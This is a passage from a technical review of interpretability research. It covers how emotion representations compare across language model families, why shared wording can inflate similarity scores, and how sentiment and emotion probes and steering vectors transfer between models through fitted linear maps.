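The wording of the prompt also matters. Maheswaran and Desarkar trained classifiers to identify the emotion of tweets from Llama's activations. Accuracy peaked at .57 in the early layers without an instruction, and at .81 in the later layers with an instruction to identify the emotion. A longer instruction with the same intent lowered the peak to .58. If researchers instruct one family and give another only raw text, they could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference between the families.

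### What a fair comparison between families needs

Every model should process the same texts in the same format and precision, and researchers should record activations from the same part of each text. They should define that part by counting characters or words, because families divide text into tokens differently and a rule such as "from the 50th token onward" can start at different places in the same text. The comparison should include base and tuned versions from each family.

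Since sharing the same texts can raise the scores, a second comparison should give the two models different texts about the same emotions. This lowers the score even for identical models, so researchers also need to know how well each model agrees with itself across different texts. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the models' tables, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are each model's correlation with itself. If two models correlate at .60, and each correlates with itself at .75, the corrected value is .80. The formula assumes that the errors in the tables are unrelated, so it doesn't apply when both models read the same passages, as in Jeong's study.

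Hollowell made this kind of comparison within the Gemma 2 family by dividing the 100 story topics into two halves. When one model's vectors came from one half and another model's came from the other, a fitted map placed 87% to 92% of held-out emotions nearest to their own vectors. When both sets of vectors came from the same model, the figure was 88% to 92%. So across different topics, vectors match almost as well between these models as within each one. However, Claude wrote all the stories, so this test doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different author. Hollowell proposes running the same tests in a second family, fitting maps between the two families, and adding stories by a different model. If a map then failed, the second set of stories would help to show whether the family or the text was responsible.

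## How much of the shared arrangement is already in the words?

When two models read the same stories, the wording alone could make their emotion vectors similar. Frightened characters tremble and hold their breath, and joyful ones laugh. Any model that registered only these words would place "afraid" near "nervous" and far from "joyful". Hollowell's October 2026 study of the Gemma 2 family reports a very close match between models, along with baselines that show how much of the match the words could explain.

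### Six Gemma 2 models on the same stories

Hollowell compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes (2B, 9B and 27B) and gave all six models the same 205,200 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, following the design of the original Claude study.

The models' similarity tables agree at .9917 to .9964, where 1 means identical. To judge these scores, we need a noise ceiling, the score a model would reach against itself if only the sample of stories changed. Hollowell's resampled copies of each model provide an estimate, because 95% of the comparisons between copies gave .9976 or more.

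The models fall slightly short of this ceiling. One model's table, suitably scaled, leaves between 0.7% and 1.7% of another model's table unexplained, compared with at most 0.5% for nearly all the resampled copies. The true ceiling for this comparison is probably higher than .9976, because two models given the same stories share the chance features of those stories, while two resampled copies don't.

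Hollowell also sorted each model's emotions into ten groups with a standard clustering method. In every model, between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors belong to the same group as the emotion. Groups from different models match about as well as groups from two runs on the same model with different random starts.

The held-out test gave an equally close match. The map from the smallest base model to the largest predicted a vector for each held-out emotion, and every prediction was closest to that emotion's actual vector in the largest model. Across all fifteen pairs of models, with each pair fitted in one direction only, just one prediction was wrong.

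Valence and arousal can't account for this. When Hollowell removed the two leading components from both models, 96.5% of the predictions were still correct. Keeping only the ten leading components of the source vectors gave 74%, and keeping forty gave 99%. The map even worked when Hollowell left out a whole group of related emotions and predicted them from the others. The models therefore share many fine distinctions, but these could still come from the text.

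### Why the same text can make unrelated models agree

Suppose that we count three words in stories about three emotions:

| Word | Afraid | Nervous | Joyful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trembling | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| laughing | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| bright | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Subtracting the average gives (2, −2, −1) for afraid, (1, −1, −2) for nervous and (−3, 3, 3) for joyful. The cosine is .82 between afraid and nervous, −.96 between afraid and joyful, and −.94 between nervous and joyful. The counts alone, without any model, form a plausible emotion geometry.

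Now take two models that have learned nothing. Each gives every word a random vector and represents a story by the average of its word vectors. Let $c_e$ be the list of word counts for emotion $e$ after subtracting the average, and let $W$ be the matrix with one word vector per row. The emotion vector is then $v_e = c_e W$ (up to a constant), and the inner product of two emotion vectors is

$$v_e \cdot v_f = c_e\,(W W^\top)\,c_f^\top \approx k\,(c_e \cdot c_f)$$

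The approximation holds because random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so $WW^\top$ is close to a constant $k$ times the identity matrix. The cosine between two emotions is therefore almost the same as the cosine between their word counts. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates, the typical error is about .02.

The second model has different random word vectors, but the word counts are the same. Both models' similarity tables are close to the table for the counts, and therefore to each other, even though the models share no learned structure.

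Such models could also pass a held-out test, because different emotions draw on the same vocabulary. The emotions used to fit the map show where the second model represents "more trembling and less laughing", so the map can place a new emotion that mixes the same words in different proportions.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports this kind of effect in image-recognition networks. Two networks with random weights had a CKA of .99, higher than the .95 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one. After a correction for similarities among the input images, the random pair's score fell to .43, well below the trained pair's. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same problem for RSA and explains that similar inputs produce similar representations in early layers, whatever features a network extracts. Comparing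 untrained language models would be the corresponding control for emotions.

### Emotion vectors without running the model

A trained model's word vectors aren't random, so Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the trained ones. A model's embedding table holds the starting vector for each token. Hollowell looked up these vectors for every story, averaged them from the 50th token onward, and then followed the usual steps. This used none of the model's layers, and word order within the averaged part made no difference.

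With the embedding-table vectors, every held-out emotion landed nearest its own vector in all thirty combinations of source and target model. The median cosines were .943 to .958, slightly lower than the .969 to .982 at two thirds of the depth. A perfect retrieval score in the later layers is therefore not evidence that those layers contribute to the match.

All six models use the same tokenizer, so their token counts are identical. Tuning also appears to change the embedding table very little, so a perfect match between a base model and its tuned version is unsurprising. But the maps between models of different sizes worked just as well.

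The embedding table still contains learned information. Training can give "trembling" and "shaking" similar vectors, for example, because they occur in similar contexts. Hollowell therefore tried a simpler baseline, a bag of words, which uses only the words in the stories and ignores their order. One set of vectors came from stories on 50 topics and the other from stories on the remaining 50. The two sets needed no map between them because both use words as coordinates. The baseline matched 87.7% of emotions correctly in one direction and 88.3% in the other. Removing the emotion names made no difference.

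| Texts behind the two sets of vectors | Different models | Same model | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stories | 99.4% to 100% | – | – |
| Random halves of the stories | 92.4% to 96.5% | 94.7% to 97.1% | – |
| Stories on different topics | 87.1% to 91.8% | 87.7% to 92.4% | 87.7% and 88.3% |

Using different stories lowers the score more than using a different Gemma 2 model. Some of the drop from the first row to the second occurs because each half contains fewer stories. On different topics, the bag of words scores within the range of the fitted maps, but near the low end.

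The texts in that last test are different, so identical input can't explain the baseline's success. Claude evidently uses similar words for an emotion whatever the topic. The retrieval test therefore can't distinguish a model that represents fear from a list of words Claude uses in frightening stories. Gemma's vectors may still contain more than word counts, since two methods can reach the same score using different information.

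### Why banning emotion words is not enough

The story prompt banned the emotion word and its synonyms. In the earlier replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell read 300 of the stories and found none that contained the word for its emotion. The vectors also don't simply detect those words. When an ordinary document contained a vector's emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time.

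Other words can still reveal the emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with three published sets of word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Each assigns a word the same vector in every context. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the 709 stories, which covered 12 emotions, under the same prompt and ban as Claude.

Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each story, built emotion vectors from the stories on most of the topics, and classified the 188 stories on the remaining 25 topics. The classifications were correct 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even with emotion vectors based only on the emotion's name, they were correct 28% to 33% of the time. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other texts about grief, whether or not the word "grief" appears.

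The same holds for human-written text. Barenholtz used Reddit comments labeled from a set of 27 emotions and measured AUC, the probability that a comment with a given emotion scores higher than one without it. The average AUC was .79 to .82, compared with .5 for guessing. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average by only about .01.

Barenholtz had no language-model scores for the emotion stories, but a similar test on sentences about pain allows a comparison. Keyword counts separated painful situations from controls with an AUC of .73, averaged word vectors reached .85 to .88, and 25 language models reached .91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors made up about half the difference between keyword counts and language models. Their scores also understate how well word associations can separate the two groups, because "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp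 pain" as in "a sharp suit".

Hollowell also looked for the emotion geometry outside Claude's stories. In 723 documents, mostly chosen because they strongly activated particular vectors, emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens (the correlation between vector similarity and shared activity was .907). Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because two vectors that point almost the same way have almost the same inner product with any activation. The result shows that the pattern persists on other text, but it doesn't show that the pattern depends on more than words.

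### Do models group emotions across different wording?

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions only through the situation. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a photo beside a small urn. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral counterparts and, for comparison, used 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words, as in "I was devastated".

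The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and a tuned version. Probes distinguished the vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models. They were less accurate at identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed when it had no emotion words. Their AUC for this task was at least .999 on the crowdsourced texts and between .933 and .989 on the vignettes, with the lowest values in the 1B models.

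Keeman then tested whether the models group texts by emotion or by type of text, using the silhouette score. This score measures how much closer texts are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher score for emotion means that a vignette about grief tends to be near a text that names grief.

| Model | Silhouette, emotion | Silhouette, type of text | Probe from keyword texts, tested on vignettes | Probe from vignettes, tested on keyword texts |
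|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | .042 | .108 | .852 (.954) | .961 (1.000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | .040 | .129 | .809 (.933) | .924 (.999) |
| Llama-3-8B, base | .044 | .117 | .927 (.988) | .947 (1.000) |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | .091 | .066 | .925 (.981) | .950 (1.000) |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | .089 | .072 | .943 (.989) | .958 (1.000) |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | .038 | .133 | .921 (.987) | .956 (1.000) |

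*The last two columns give AUC, with the AUC of a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test in parentheses.*

Only tuned Llama-3-8B and base Gemma-2-9B group texts more by emotion. Tuning shifts Llama-3-8B toward grouping by emotion and Gemma-2-9B away from it, so there is no consistent difference between the families. All the scores are close to 0, and the two kinds of text differ in author and style as well as in emotion words. Another test, of whether each emotion's vignettes cluster across topics, found no significant clustering after correction for 48 comparisons. Keeman estimates that this test, with four vignettes per emotion and topic, had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed.

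In every model, probes trained on vignettes worked better on keyword texts than probes trained on keyword texts did on vignettes. Keeman attributes this to the keyword-trained probes relying partly on words that the vignettes lack. Probes trained on vignettes have to use cues from the situation, which are still present when a text also names the emotion.

Keyword texts are easier to classify, which explains part of the difference. To allow for this, we can compare each score with the one in parentheses. In tuned Llama-3-8B, a probe trained on keyword texts scores .056 lower than that on the vignettes, and a probe trained on vignettes scores .050 lower on the keyword texts. This reduces the advantage of training on vignettes from 2.5 points to 0.6. In the two 1B models the advantage remains about 5 to 6 points, so the evidence for Keeman's explanation is much stronger in those models than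 in the larger ones.

Keeman also checked whether the probes simply detect vivid writing. In tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the probe gave 24 vivid but neutral passages, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, an average probability of .32 of being emotional at layer 0. By layer 10 this had dropped to .04, compared with .999 for the vignettes. Keeman describes layer 0 as a bag-of-words classifier, but it can't be one if its values are token embeddings, because the activations come from a colon at the end of the prompt, and a colon's embedding is the same whatever text precedes it. The layer 0 scores therefore probably reflect processing by at least one layer. Either way, the later layers separate emotional situations from vivid descriptions much better than layer 0 does.

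These vignettes contain no emotion words, but other words in them still hint at the emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the set to 192 vignettes, each paired with a neutral version that keeps the characters, setting and sentence structure. In one pair, a father finds his daughter's college fund either emptied by his brother or up by 4%. A standard list of positive and negative words still distinguished the vignettes from the neutral versions, because of words such as "death", "died" and "wrong". None of Keeman's three checks used averaged word vectors, which detect subtler associations.

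The matched pairs could still improve comparisons between families, because subtracting a model's activation on the neutral version would remove much of what comes from the characters and setting. The larger set also has more vignettes for testing geometry, and Keeman considered the first set too small for that. Keeman published the larger set without new experiments on models.

### What the layers add

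In Hollowell's data, the layers contribute most clearly to the representation of arousal. The table shows the correlations of the first component with human valence ratings and of the second with arousal ratings.

| Gemma 2 model | Valence, embedding table | Valence, two thirds depth | Arousal, embedding table | Arousal, two thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | .485 | .711 | .125 | .499 |
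| 2B, tuned | .485 | .764 | .128 | .363 |
| 9B, base | .507 | .715 | .150 | .577 |
| 9B, tuned | .500 | .777 | .174 | .554 |
| 27B, base | .479 | .720 | .179 | .668 |
| 27B, tuned | .479 | .772 | .178 | .578 |

The correlation for valence is already moderately strong in the embedding table, and the layers raise it by .21 to .29. The correlations for arousal start so low that none of the six is significant, and the layers raise them by .24 to .49, although the gain at 2B depends on which of two neighboring layers is used. Hollowell suggests that valence may depend more on words and arousal more on situations, but notes that these tests can't establish whether this is true.

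The layers also change the rest of the arrangement. In the earlier replication, Hollowell found an agreement of .882 between the similarity tables from base Gemma 2 27B's embedding table and its layer 31. If all six models started from the same table and their layers changed it by that much, but in unrelated ways, their final tables would agree at only about .78 (.882 squared). The actual agreement is above .99, so the layers of different Gemma 2 models probably change the arrangement in much the same way.

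This is only a rough estimate, because the .882 comes from one model. It also concerns only the Gemma 2 family. The six models share a tokenizer and much of their training data, and Google trained the 2B and 9B sizes to imitate a larger model. Similar changes within Gemma 2 don't show that the layers of Llama or Mistral would make similar changes.

### The word baseline that comparisons between families lack

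Jeong gave all twelve models the same short third-person passages, so the correlations between families, which average .825 without Gemma-3 1B, include any agreement that the wording alone would produce. Shuffling the emotion labels wouldn't show how much of the correlation comes from wording, because it removes the match in word counts along with any match the models learned.

The missing control is a similarity table built from the words of the same passages. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between two models' tables, and $r_{AW}$ and $r_{BW}$ are their correlations with the word table, the correlation that remains after allowing for the words is

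$$r_{AB\cdot W} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AW}\,r_{BW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AW}^2)(1-r_{BW}^2)}}$$

With $r_{AB}$ at .825, the remaining correlation would be .73 if both models correlated with the word table at .60. It would fall to .51 if they correlated with the table at .80, and to .22 at .88. Without the word table, we can't tell which of these is closest for Jeong's models. Each model's own embedding table would provide a second baseline, which includes learned associations between words.

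Such a correction can remove too much. Guilt and shame may share vocabulary because they are similar emotions, and the correction would discount a model's representation of that similarity. The corrected value would measure what two families share beyond the words, not the overall similarity of their emotion representations.

Shared wording can't explain some of the evidence from different families. Xing and colleagues aligned three models using ordinary ImageNet photographs, without emotion labels or stories. They then averaged the models' vectors for each emotion in the aligned space and mapped the averages back into each model. In all three, the averaged vectors favored emotion-related words as output, even in Ministral-3, whose original vectors were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two. Shared word counts could give two models the same arrangement of emotions, but they wouldn't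 make a map fitted on photographs line up the emotion directions. The published word lists are only examples, so they don't measure how much the models share beyond the words.

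## Does a probe built in one model work in another?

The strongest tests of probes across families use sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, rather than a full set of emotions. A sentiment probe can separate joy from fear, but not fear from anger, because both are negative. Sentiment is close to valence, so these tests concern the most stable axis of the emotion geometry. No study appears to have transferred probes for several emotions from one family to another and tested them there on labeled texts. Keeman tested probes for eight emotions on new kinds of text, but only in the models they came from. Xing and colleagues transferred six emotion vectors between families, but used them to steer models rather than to classify texts.

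Probes from different models can disagree even when each works well in its own model. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports AUCs of at least .996 for empathy probes in Phi-3, Qwen and Dolphin, yet the Qwen and Dolphin probes agreed only to a limited extent on the same texts written by Phi-3. The paper attributes this to the models' different coordinates and proposes fitting an alignment between them. But if each probe read its own model's activations, different coordinates can't explain the disagreement, and the probes probably learned different cues.

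### One rule for steering, another for probing

To connect model A with model B, researchers run the same texts through both and fit a linear map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations on one text, each $M$ is a matrix and each $b$ is a constant offset.

Steering adds a vector $\delta_A$ to A's activation. The offset cancels, so the mapped activation in B changes by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$. A probe $w_A$ instead turns an activation into a score, $w_A^\top h_A$. To get that score from B's activation, we have to map the activation back to A:

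$$w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top\big(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\big)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

This gives a separate rule for each use:

$$\text{steering: } \delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad \text{probing: } w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\,w_A$$

The toy models from earlier show why the rules differ. The map from model A to model C halves the second axis, arousal, and the map back doubles it. A steering vector therefore has to move half as far along that axis in C, while a probe has to give it twice the weight to produce the same scores. In A, the vector (2, 2) moves sad, at (−1, −1), to excited, at (1, 1). The steering rule turns it into (2, 1), which makes the same change in C. The probe (1, 1) adds pleasantness and arousal, and scores both calm and angry at 0 in A. The probing rule turns it into (1, 2), which still scores both at 0 in C. The steering rule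 would turn it into (1, 0.5), which scores calm at 0.75 and angry at −0.75.

A pure rotation $Q$ doesn't shrink any direction, and the map back is its inverse, $Q^\top$. The probing rule therefore gives $(Q^\top)^\top w_A = Q\,w_A$, the same result as the steering rule. Studies that align models by rotation, such as those by Hollowell and by Xing and colleagues, don't need to distinguish between probing and steering.

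Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied both rules between models of different sizes in the same family. They transferred a probe from the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia to the 160-million-parameter version. The transferred probe's average accuracy over eight classification tasks was about the same as that of a probe trained in the larger model. They left tests between families to future work.

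There is also a theoretical reason to expect such transfer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that if two models give the same outputs for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map plus an offset relates their final-layer activations. Every linear probe in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other that gives the same scores. Real families never match so exactly, and most probes read earlier layers. A second result in the paper is more useful in practice. For a set of probes to transfer, two models need to correspond only along the directions those probes read.

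### LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on the instruction-tuned models LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral, unlabeled Wikipedia texts, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. They then carried directions for two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a Yelp review, from one model to another in all six ordered pairs, which gave twelve results.

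For steering, they used the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, which for sentiment is the average activation on positive reviews minus the average on negative ones. For probing, they adjusted it:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how much activations vary among texts with the same label. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which those texts differ widely, and $\lambda$ limits the adjustment. Within each model, the best sentiment probe had an AUC of .97 to .98. In Gemma, the unadjusted mean difference had an AUC of only .63.

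A probe carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance (AUC minus .5) of the target model's own probe. A carried mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases. For sentiment, the steering effect is the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strengths so that each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The table shows the sentiment results as shares of the target's own results.

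| From and to | Probe, probing rule | Probe, steering rule | Probe, rotation | Mean difference, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | .89 | .84 | .95 | .93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | .86 | −.10 | .57 | .72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | .91 | .86 | .95 | .65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | .91 | .17 | .76 | .70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | .91 | .86 | .93 | .70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | .91 | .85 | .93 | .81 |

The shares in the first column correspond to AUCs of about .91 to .94. They make the carried probes look closer to the native ones than they are, because AUC can't exceed 1. Near that ceiling, a probe can separate two classes much less cleanly and lose little AUC. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also converted AUC to $d'$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations:

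$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. From LLaMA to Gemma, for example, AUC falls from .98 to .91, but $d'$ falls from about 2.8 to 1.9. On this scale the carried probes keep 65% to 79% of the native separation, and they beat the steering share in 9 of 12 cases instead of 11. All three exceptions are sentiment pairs. For sentiment, then, probing and steering each come out ahead in three pairs, and there is no clear sign that probes transfer better.

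Sadeghi and Becker also set thresholds in advance, counting a share of at least .8 as strong and one below .5 as weak. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between these thresholds. One truthfulness case was strong for probing but weak for steering, and the two sentiment transfers into Qwen were strong for both. The twelve results come from only three models, so an oddity in one model affects many of them.

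The maps fit the reviews poorly, explaining only 23% to 47% of the variance, compared with 48% to 70% on new neutral texts. Across all the concept texts, the range is 13% to 47%. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the maps' poor fit rather than from a difference between the models. The probes still work, which is consistent with Lee and Kondor's point that a probe depends only on the directions it reads.

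### Why Gemma is a hard case

The choice of rule matters most for Gemma. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment probes into Gemma with the steering rule, performance fell to about chance. A rotation also did worse than the probing rule there, although it did slightly better in the other four pairs. Rotations are therefore often, but not always, good enough for transferring probes.

The likely cause is Gemma's mean difference. Most of its length lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so it separates positive from negative reviews poorly. Adding it to Gemma's activations still makes the output more positive, because part of it does concern sentiment. A direction carried forward into a model tends to resemble that model's own mean difference, so a direction carried forward into Gemma also makes a bad probe.

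Comparing directions by cosine would have been misleading here. The sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −.17 and −.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference direction, no better than directions computed from shuffled labels, but they produced 72% and 70% of that direction's steering effect. Directions closer to the probe had higher cosines, up to .50 from LLaMA and .64 from Qwen.

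Emotion vectors are also differences between averages, so they may have the same problem. In a model like Gemma-3-12B, an emotion vector might be a poor probe and look different from its counterpart in another family, even if both models represent the emotion well. The cleaning step in the Claude study, which removes the main directions of variation on neutral text, may help. A full adjustment for $\Sigma_W$ would be more thorough because it uses the variation among texts about the same emotion.

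### Eleven models and the texts used to fit the map

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested a sentiment probe on a much larger set of eleven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models form 110 ordered pairs, 92 of them between families. The probe is the difference between a model's average activations on 50 positive and 50 negative movie reviews, with a threshold halfway between the two averages. On average, each model's own probe classified 89.5% of 500 new reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

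To carry a probe, they mapped the source model's activations on the 100 labeled reviews into the target and rebuilt the probe from the mapped activations. They used no labels from the target model. What they varied was the unlabeled text behind the map:

| Texts used to fit the map | Coverage score | Accuracy | Difference from native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mathematics problems | .30 | 57.5% | −32.0 |
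| 5,400 general questions | .63 | 81.7% | −7.8 |
| General questions and 10 movie reviews | .67 | 85.4% | −4.1 |
| General questions and 256 Yelp reviews | .87 | 88.6% | −0.9 |
| General questions and 256 movie reviews | .90 | 89.6% | +0.2 |

With a few hundred unlabeled reviews, probes carried over from another model were as accurate as probes built in the model itself. Random directions scored 52.2%, and random directions carried through the general map scored 47.5%, so the map alone doesn't produce the result. The 18 pairs within families don't explain it either, because even if they had all reached 100%, the pairs between families would still average about 87.6%.

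The carried probes match the native probes on average partly because Qwen2.5-1.5B's native probe was weak. It was right only 67% of the time, and the carried probes beat it, which raised their average relative to the native probes. The native probes were also trained on just 100 labeled reviews, and carrying a probe helps most when the target model has few labeled examples. In a separate comparison, a probe carried through a map fitted on data that included ten unlabeled reviews was 3.6 points less accurate than the native probe, while one built in the target model from ten labeled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. With 256 reviews, building the probe in the target model was slightly better than carrying it over.

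Rebuilding a probe from mapped averages amounts to using the steering rule, which failed for Gemma in the other study. It can work here because the native probes are mean differences, and in most of these models the mean difference is a good probe. The three Gemma 2 models score 94% to 96% with their mean-difference probes. Armstrong and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length, used a later layer and ended each prompt with the word "Sentiment:". Any of these choices, or the newer Gemma generation in the other study, could explain why the Gemma results differ.

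The results also extend to base models, though Armstrong and colleagues tested only four and ran the test once. As before, the texts used to build the map made a large difference. Between two base models, the general map kept 48% of the native probe's above-chance accuracy, and adding reviews to those texts raised this to 97%.

### What the coverage score measures

A regression that maps one model's representations to another's can learn only the directions in which its training texts vary. If the texts don't differ in sentiment, the regression has no data on how sentiment in one model relates to sentiment in the other. Ridge regression shrinks the parts of the map it can't learn toward zero, so a probe transferred with that map loses whatever the texts don't cover.

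The coverage score is the share of the probe's length that survives this shrinking. Let $a_i$ be the probe's component along direction $i$, $s_i$ the amount by which the training texts vary along that direction in the source model, and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. Then

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\dfrac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose half of a probe's squared length lies along a direction in which the texts vary greatly ($s = 99\lambda$), and the other half along a direction in which they don't vary. The map keeps 99% of the first component and none of the second, so $c$ is .70.

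Armstrong and colleagues prove that this limits the error. If the two models are linearly related on the texts in question, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried probe and the expected native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, the angle is at most 26 degrees at the coverage of .90 in the last row of the table, 51 degrees at .63 and 73 degrees at .30. A larger $\kappa$ loosens these limits.

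The same reasoning explains earlier reports that maps between models fail when the subject changes. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on each of nine kinds of question, including mathematics, law and programming. At the middle layer, a map reached an $R^2$ of .48 on new questions of its own kind, but −1.94 on the other eight kinds. A negative $R^2$ means the map's predictions were worse than predicting the same average activation for every question. One map fitted on all nine kinds reached .47. So a single linear map can work for all nine subjects, and the failures came from applying maps to texts unlike those they were fitted on. A map fitted on several subjects can still fail on a new one, since a map fitted on eight kinds scored −.62 on the ninth.

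For sentiment, coverage is only a rough guide to how well a probe transfers. Its rank correlation with the accuracy difference was .45 over 4,510 runs, and for a given set of training texts it didn't predict which pairs of models would transfer well. In the table, the first ten reviews raise coverage by only .04 but remove almost half of the accuracy loss. One reason may be that coverage concerns only the probe's direction, while accuracy also depends on its threshold between positive and negative. A map that shifts all reviews by the same amount moves the threshold but leaves the direction intact. Such a shift doesn't affect AUC, which Sadeghi and Becker used.

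Other evidence also supports fitting maps on texts that include ones like those the probe will read. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted maps between models' final layers on the texts of each task. Classifiers transferred through these maps, including one for sentiment, kept most of their accuracy. Adding unlabeled reviews to the Wikipedia texts in Sadeghi and Becker's study would be a simple test of how much of the loss they found comes from the maps.

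### Which layers to connect

Both of the larger sentiment studies connect layers at the same relative depth, which may lose some accuracy. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead mapped several source layers to each target layer, using weights learned from data. They tested 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Between models of similar size, the share of correct matches in one retrieval test rose from .73 with fixed relative depth to .83 with the learned weights. Limiting each target layer to a single source layer worsened every retrieval score.

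They also used these maps to apply one model's probe for hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) to another model. The maps brought the second model's activations into the space where the probe was built, which has the same purpose as the probing rule. The probe transferred better with the learned maps than with the alternatives they tried.

They didn't test emotions, but the choice of layer could matter for emotions too, since valence is most prominent at different depths in Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B.

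### From sentiment to several emotions

A sentiment probe can succeed by using words such as "awful" and "delightful". Random directions don't control for this, because they don't pick up any sentiment. A better control would be a classifier that uses only word counts, tested on the same reviews. Keeman's vignettes without emotion words would make the task harder for both the probe and the classifier.

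A test with several emotions would build a probe for each emotion in the first model, carry it to the second by the probing rule, and compare it there with a native probe on labeled texts. The test should also report which emotions the carried probes confuse, because if an anger probe also responds to fear and sadness, little more than valence may have transferred. Hollowell's matches among 171 emotions are encouraging, but they come from one model family and from averages over many stories, not single texts.

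Researchers would need to choose the unlabeled texts for the map carefully. Movie reviews vary mostly in how favorable they are, so a map built with them could preserve valence well but lose the difference between guilt and shame. To transfer probes for both emotions, researchers would have to include texts that express each one, though they wouldn't need to label those texts.

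## Can an emotion vector from one model steer another?

Steering tests whether a direction from one model changes another model's output. A successful probe doesn't show this, because it may read information that the second model never uses. The most direct evidence for emotions comes from Xing and colleagues, who rotated emotion vectors from one vision-language model into another and recorded how the second model then described people in photographs.

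### Adding Ministral-3's vectors to Qwen3-VL

Xing and colleagues used the rotations $R$ that they had fitted on 3,000 neutral faces or 3,000 ImageNet photographs, without any emotion vectors or emotion labels. They rotated Ministral-3's vector $v_e$ for an emotion $e$ and added it to Qwen3-VL's activation $h_t$ at every position $t$ that represents part of the image:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,\bar\rho\;v_e R$$

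The vector $v_e$ has length 1, $\bar\rho$ is the average length of Qwen3-VL's activations at that layer, and $s$ is the steering strength. At $s = .5$, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

The researchers showed Qwen3-VL 283 AffectNet photographs that they had not used to build the vectors and that the model had classified correctly in an earlier run. They asked how the person in each photograph felt, started the model's answer with "They feel", and recorded the probabilities of "angry", "disgusted", "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "surprised" as the next word. The table shows the average change in log-probability for the word that matches the added vector and for the other five words.

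| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with native | Matching word | Other five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3's, not rotated | .00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3's, rotation from neutral faces | .70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Ministral-3's, rotation from ImageNet | .47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3's, random rotation | .02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Random, at right angles to native | .00 | +0.27 | +0.09 |

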